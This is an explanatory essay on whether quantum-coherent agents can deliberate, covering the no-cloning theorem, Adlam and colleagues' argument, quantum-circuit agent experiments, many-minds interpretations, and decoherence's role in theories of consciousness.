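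$$(a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle)(a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle)=a^2|0\rangle|0\rangle+ab\,|0\rangle|1\rangle+ab\,|1\rangle|0\rangle+b^2|1\rangle|1\rangle$$

The two results agree only if *a* or *b* is zero, so no machine can copy every quantum state. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published this proof of the no-cloning theorem in 1982.

A machine can copy different states only if they are perfectly distinguishable. If two states have an overlap *s*, two copies of each would have an overlap of *s*². Unitary evolution preserves overlaps, so *s* must equal *s*², which means the states are either perfectly distinguishable (*s* = 0) or identical (*s* = 1). Pointer states are perfectly distinguishable, at least for all practical purposes, so a decohered environment contains plenty of information that an agent can copy.

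An agent surrounded by unknown quantum states could swap one of them into its memory instead of copying it. But the swap would remove the state from the environment, so a model of it would not help the agent predict the effects of its actions there.

Imperfect copying is possible, but its quality falls as the number of copies grows. Physicists measure this quality by fidelity, the chance that a test would find a system in the intended state. The best machine for copying an unknown qubit makes *M* equally good copies, each with a fidelity of

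$$F=\frac{2M+1}{3M}$$

This fidelity is 5/6 for two copies and 0.7 for ten, and it falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. An agent that kept the original and picked a second state at random would have an average fidelity of 3/4. An agent's information about each action therefore gets worse as it tries to compare more of them.

### Why choosing is difficult even with perfect copies

Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the environment happens to contain many systems in the same unknown state, so the agent does not need to clone anything. They argue that linearity would still stop the agent from choosing the best action.

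In their example, each system is in the state

$$|\psi\rangle=\sqrt{\tfrac34}\,|0\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac14}\,|1\rangle$$

The agent's goal is to get a system into |0⟩. It can either leave the system alone or flip it, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. To compare these actions, it leaves one system alone, flips another, and lets the two results control what it does to a third. If only one test produces |0⟩, the agent applies that test's action to the third system. If the tests tie, it applies an equal superposition of the two actions. Nothing measures the test results, so all four cases in the table are components of one superposition.

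| Result of the two tests | Weight | What happens to the third system | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only leaving alone succeeds | 9/16 | Left alone | 3/4 |
| Only flipping succeeds | 1/16 | Flipped | 1/4 |
| Both succeed | 3/16 | Superposition of both actions | 1/2 |
| Both fail | 3/16 | Superposition of both actions | 1/2 |

The overall fidelity is

$$\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac{6}{16}\cdot\tfrac12=0.625$$

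Leaving the third system alone without deliberation would have given 0.75. An ideal agent would choose that action outright. But a linear operation that gives the right response to each clear result must turn a superposition of results into a superposition of responses.

If the agent knows in advance that every system will be in either |0⟩ or |1⟩, the same procedure works perfectly, with a fidelity of 1. If a system is in |0⟩, the first test succeeds and the second fails, so the agent leaves the third system alone. If it is in |1⟩, the results are reversed, so the agent flips the third system.

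Adlam and her co-authors also tried four such circuits on 26 states. The average fidelity was between 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a randomly chosen state. With perfect copies, a circuit that tested only the flip did as well as the circuit that compared flipping with not flipping.

This part of the argument is weaker than the part about cloning, because every circuit tests each action only once. A classical agent whose tests succeeded at random with the same probabilities would also score 0.625, since one trial of each action is poor evidence. If the agent instead tests each action on ten systems, counts the successes and repeats the action with the higher total, the fidelity rises to about 0.746, almost the 0.75 of the better action. A coherent circuit can follow this procedure, because counting is reversible as long as the circuit keeps the test results. Linearity still rules out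 a perfect choice, but an agent with many copies can choose reliably. The main obstacle is that natural environments do not supply dozens of systems in the same unknown state, and the no-cloning theorem prevents the agent from making them.

### Records without an outside environment

A known basis makes deliberation possible, but the basis does not have to come from decoherence by the outside world. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, built very simple agents from a few qubits of an IBM quantum computer. Their experiment is a version of Wigner's thought experiment, in which a friend measures a quantum system inside a sealed laboratory and an outsider describes the whole laboratory as being in a superposition.

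Each agent received one qubit of an entangled pair, recorded whether it was in |0⟩ or |1⟩, and acted on the record. The simplest agent switched another qubit on or left it off. A second agent used the record to guess the result of a later measurement and was right 71.5 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent expected on perfect hardware. The most complex agent used the record to decide how much to bet on a later result. An experimenter's program then either read the record or reversed everything the agent had done and measured the original qubit.

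The researchers combined the correlations between the two qubits of the pair into a single number, *S*. If the hardware were otherwise perfect and a share *r* of the coherence survived the reversal, this number would be

$$S=\sqrt2\,(1+r)-2$$

This value would be 0.83 if the agent's record had left no trace outside the circuit, and −0.59 if it had leaked completely. The measured values were 0.47 for the simplest agent and 0.31 for the one that placed bets. These circuits therefore stored information and acted on it while staying largely coherent.

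The experiment does not refute Adlam and colleagues, because the experimenters chose the basis in which the agents kept their records. They also worked out the betting policy beforehand, so the circuit did not compare actions itself. The agents' records and actions also disappeared when the program reversed a circuit, so Laux and Cavalcanti excluded those runs when they scored the agents' performance.

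A coherent circuit with a built-in basis could go further and compare actions. Take a single system in the state |ψ⟩ from the earlier example, and suppose the agent records it on two blank qubits, as the copying machine does. The agent leaves one record alone and flips the other to test its two options, and then lets the results control what it does to the system:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac34}\,|0\rangle|0,1\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac14}\,|1\rangle|1,0\rangle\;\to\;|0\rangle\left(\sqrt{\tfrac34}\,|0,1\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac14}\,|1,0\rangle\right)$$

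The system reaches |0⟩ with certainty, although it began in a superposition and nothing outside the circuit took part. The agent leaves the system alone in one component of the superposition and flips it in the other, much as an agent in Everett's theory makes a separate choice in each branch. While the agent's records exist, they decohere the system, so the agent's own memory acts as the environment.

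An agent therefore needs its senses, memory and actions to share a basis. If its memory recorded "right" or "left" while its surroundings contained only "up" and "down", the records would be random and useless. An engineer can build a shared basis into a circuit, but animals got theirs from decoherence. Air and light respond to the positions of objects, so an eye, a brain and a hand can all use information about position.

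Agents also have to delete information. *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?* accepts the argument about agency and adds that no reversible process can delete an unknown quantum state. In practice, a system deletes information by passing it irreversibly into its surroundings. An agent that changes its mind and clears its memory for the next problem therefore needs somewhere to discard old records, and a warm environment that never returns them works well.

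### Simpler agents and mixed ones

The argument depends on a demanding definition of agency. FQxI's *The Quantum Agent* defines an agent more loosely, as anything that observes something, processes the information and acts on it, so even a logic gate qualifies. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook classification begins with reflex agents such as thermostats, which follow fixed rules. An agent that needs only one calculation for each input does not have to copy anything, and Adlam and colleagues accept that a fully coherent system could do that calculation exactly.

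They reply that a fixed rule is not enough for a complicated world. A table listing the best action for every combination of weather, bus delays and personal goals would be impossibly long and would give no guidance in situations its maker had not foreseen. This is a good defence of their definition for the woman's vote, which she reaches by comparing alternatives, but it is less convincing for habits and quick reactions, such as catching a falling glass, which people also count as things they do.

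The argument is also limited to agents that are coherent throughout. In Kauffman's theory the mind repeatedly decoheres, and Stapp accepts that the brain is a mixture of nearly classical alternatives, so the argument refutes neither theory. But theories like these must show where the classical resources enter and why the quantum ones are still needed.

The challenge poses a dilemma for the Penrose–Hameroff theory. If the quantum processes in microtubules do not use the basis in which information reaches them, they cannot copy that information for deliberation. If they do use that basis and only turn its states into one another, a classical circuit could do the same, and the superpositions seem unnecessary.

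The second half of the dilemma is not conclusive. A quantum computer's input and output are in the same known basis, but superpositions in between let it solve some problems in far fewer steps than any known classical method. A quantum part of the brain could be useful in the same way. A theorist would have to say what problem it solves and show that nerve cells alone could not solve it fast enough. Kauffman and Stapp do not try to show this, because they introduce quantum processes to let the mind influence the brain, not to speed up the brain's calculations.

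A theory that puts experience in the quantum part and deliberation in the classical part also has to connect the two. The physicists Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin, like Georgiev, identify a person's conscious state with a quantum state that nobody can clone, which is meant to explain why experiences are private. But the woman remembers what she heard in the debate and uses it to decide how to vote. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that the brain prepares the same conscious state many times and measures the copies to form a memory. Adlam and colleagues object that the brain could not produce those copies from an unknown state. If it always prepared the state in a known basis, others could copy it too, and the explanation of privacy would fail. People also experience deliberating and choosing, which is hard to explain if the deliberation happens in a part of the brain that has no experience.

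### Decoherence and the place of observers

Physicists had used decoherence to explain the situation of observers long before 2025. In 1970 Zeh combined it with Everett's theory to produce the first many-minds view. When an observer's brain enters a superposition of seeing "up" and seeing "down", decoherence makes the two components independent, and Zeh suggested that a separate consciousness goes with each.

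The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer developed a different version in 1988. They argued that a mind is never in a superposition, because a person who looks at a detector is certain of having seen one definite result. In their theory, every person has infinitely many minds. When the brain enters a superposition, each mind goes at random to one of the components, with probabilities given by the Born rule. If each person had only one mind, the woman's mind might go to the component in which the motion passes and her neighbour's to the one in which it fails. The neighbour she talked to would then be a body with no mind. Because each person has infinitely many minds, some go to every component.

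This theory explains why experience is always definite, but it gives minds no influence. The brain's state follows the Schrödinger equation no matter which component each mind ends up in. If the component for "arm up" has a weight of 0.7, 70 percent of the woman's minds experience raising her arm, and none of them affects the movement. Kauffman wanted to avoid this result.

In Zurek's "existential interpretation," an observer's memories are physical states that decoherence keeps stable, so what observers know is part of what they physically are, and no separate mind is needed. An observer who remembers the outcome "up" finds that all the other records within reach agree. This explains why the world seems single and stable to someone who can already remember and compare records, but not how that person makes a decision.

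James Hartle, working with Murray Gell-Mann, came closest to the recent argument about agency. Their version of quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to alternative histories of the universe only if the histories do not interfere, which decoherence ensures. They describe people and animals as "information gathering and utilizing systems", which use records to predict the future and act on their predictions. Such systems evolved to track quantities like position because decohered histories of these quantities follow regular, nearly classical patterns. Hartle's account explains why living things rely on this particular basis, while the no-cloning argument explains why deliberation needs some such basis.

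In these accounts, decoherence happens before there are any agents. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025) instead makes the division between system and environment depend on the agent, and counts an interaction as a measurement only if it can stabilise decohered outcomes for an embodied agent with particular abilities. This may describe well what a person can use as a fact, but it cannot explain how the first agents arose, because before them there was no agent to make the division.

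Dugić, Ćirković and Raković make a more speculative proposal in *On a Possible Physical Metatheory of Consciousness*. They start from the fact that the same matter can be divided into parts in different ways. For example, physicists can describe a hydrogen atom as an electron and a proton, or in terms of the atom's centre and the distance between the two particles. Decoherence may occur under one division and not another. Dugić and colleagues infer that the conditions for decoherence determine which physical systems can be the basis of consciousness. At most, this narrows down the candidates. A stone has a well-defined boundary and decoheres readily, but that is no reason to think it is conscious.

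### Why a condition is not a mechanism

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. Decoherence keeps the strip in a definite position, which records the temperature and determines whether the switch is closed. The thermostat therefore has the same stable basis as the woman's brain, as do the ballot papers at an election. Because decoherence provides this basis for all three, it cannot explain what the woman has and the thermostat lacks, including her experience and her ability to compare reasons.

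Decoherence also cannot explain why she votes one way and not the other, because her brain needs stable records equally whether she raises her arm or keeps it down. Investigators of a house fire likewise look for a spark rather than oxygen, because the oxygen was also there on all the days when the house did not burn. They would blame oxygen only in an unusual case, such as a leak into a sealed chamber that normally contains none.

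Decoherence could be responsible for her vote in that stronger sense if it varied with her decisions, and Kauffman's theory would need something like this. But water molecules and ions collide with the ions in her nerve cells at practically the same rate whether she supports the motion or opposes it. Even if a superposition of a firing and a resting cell lasted a thousand times longer than it does, it would still disappear long before a nerve impulse ended, and she would vote the same way. She might not have raised her arm, though, if she had heard a better argument against the motion.
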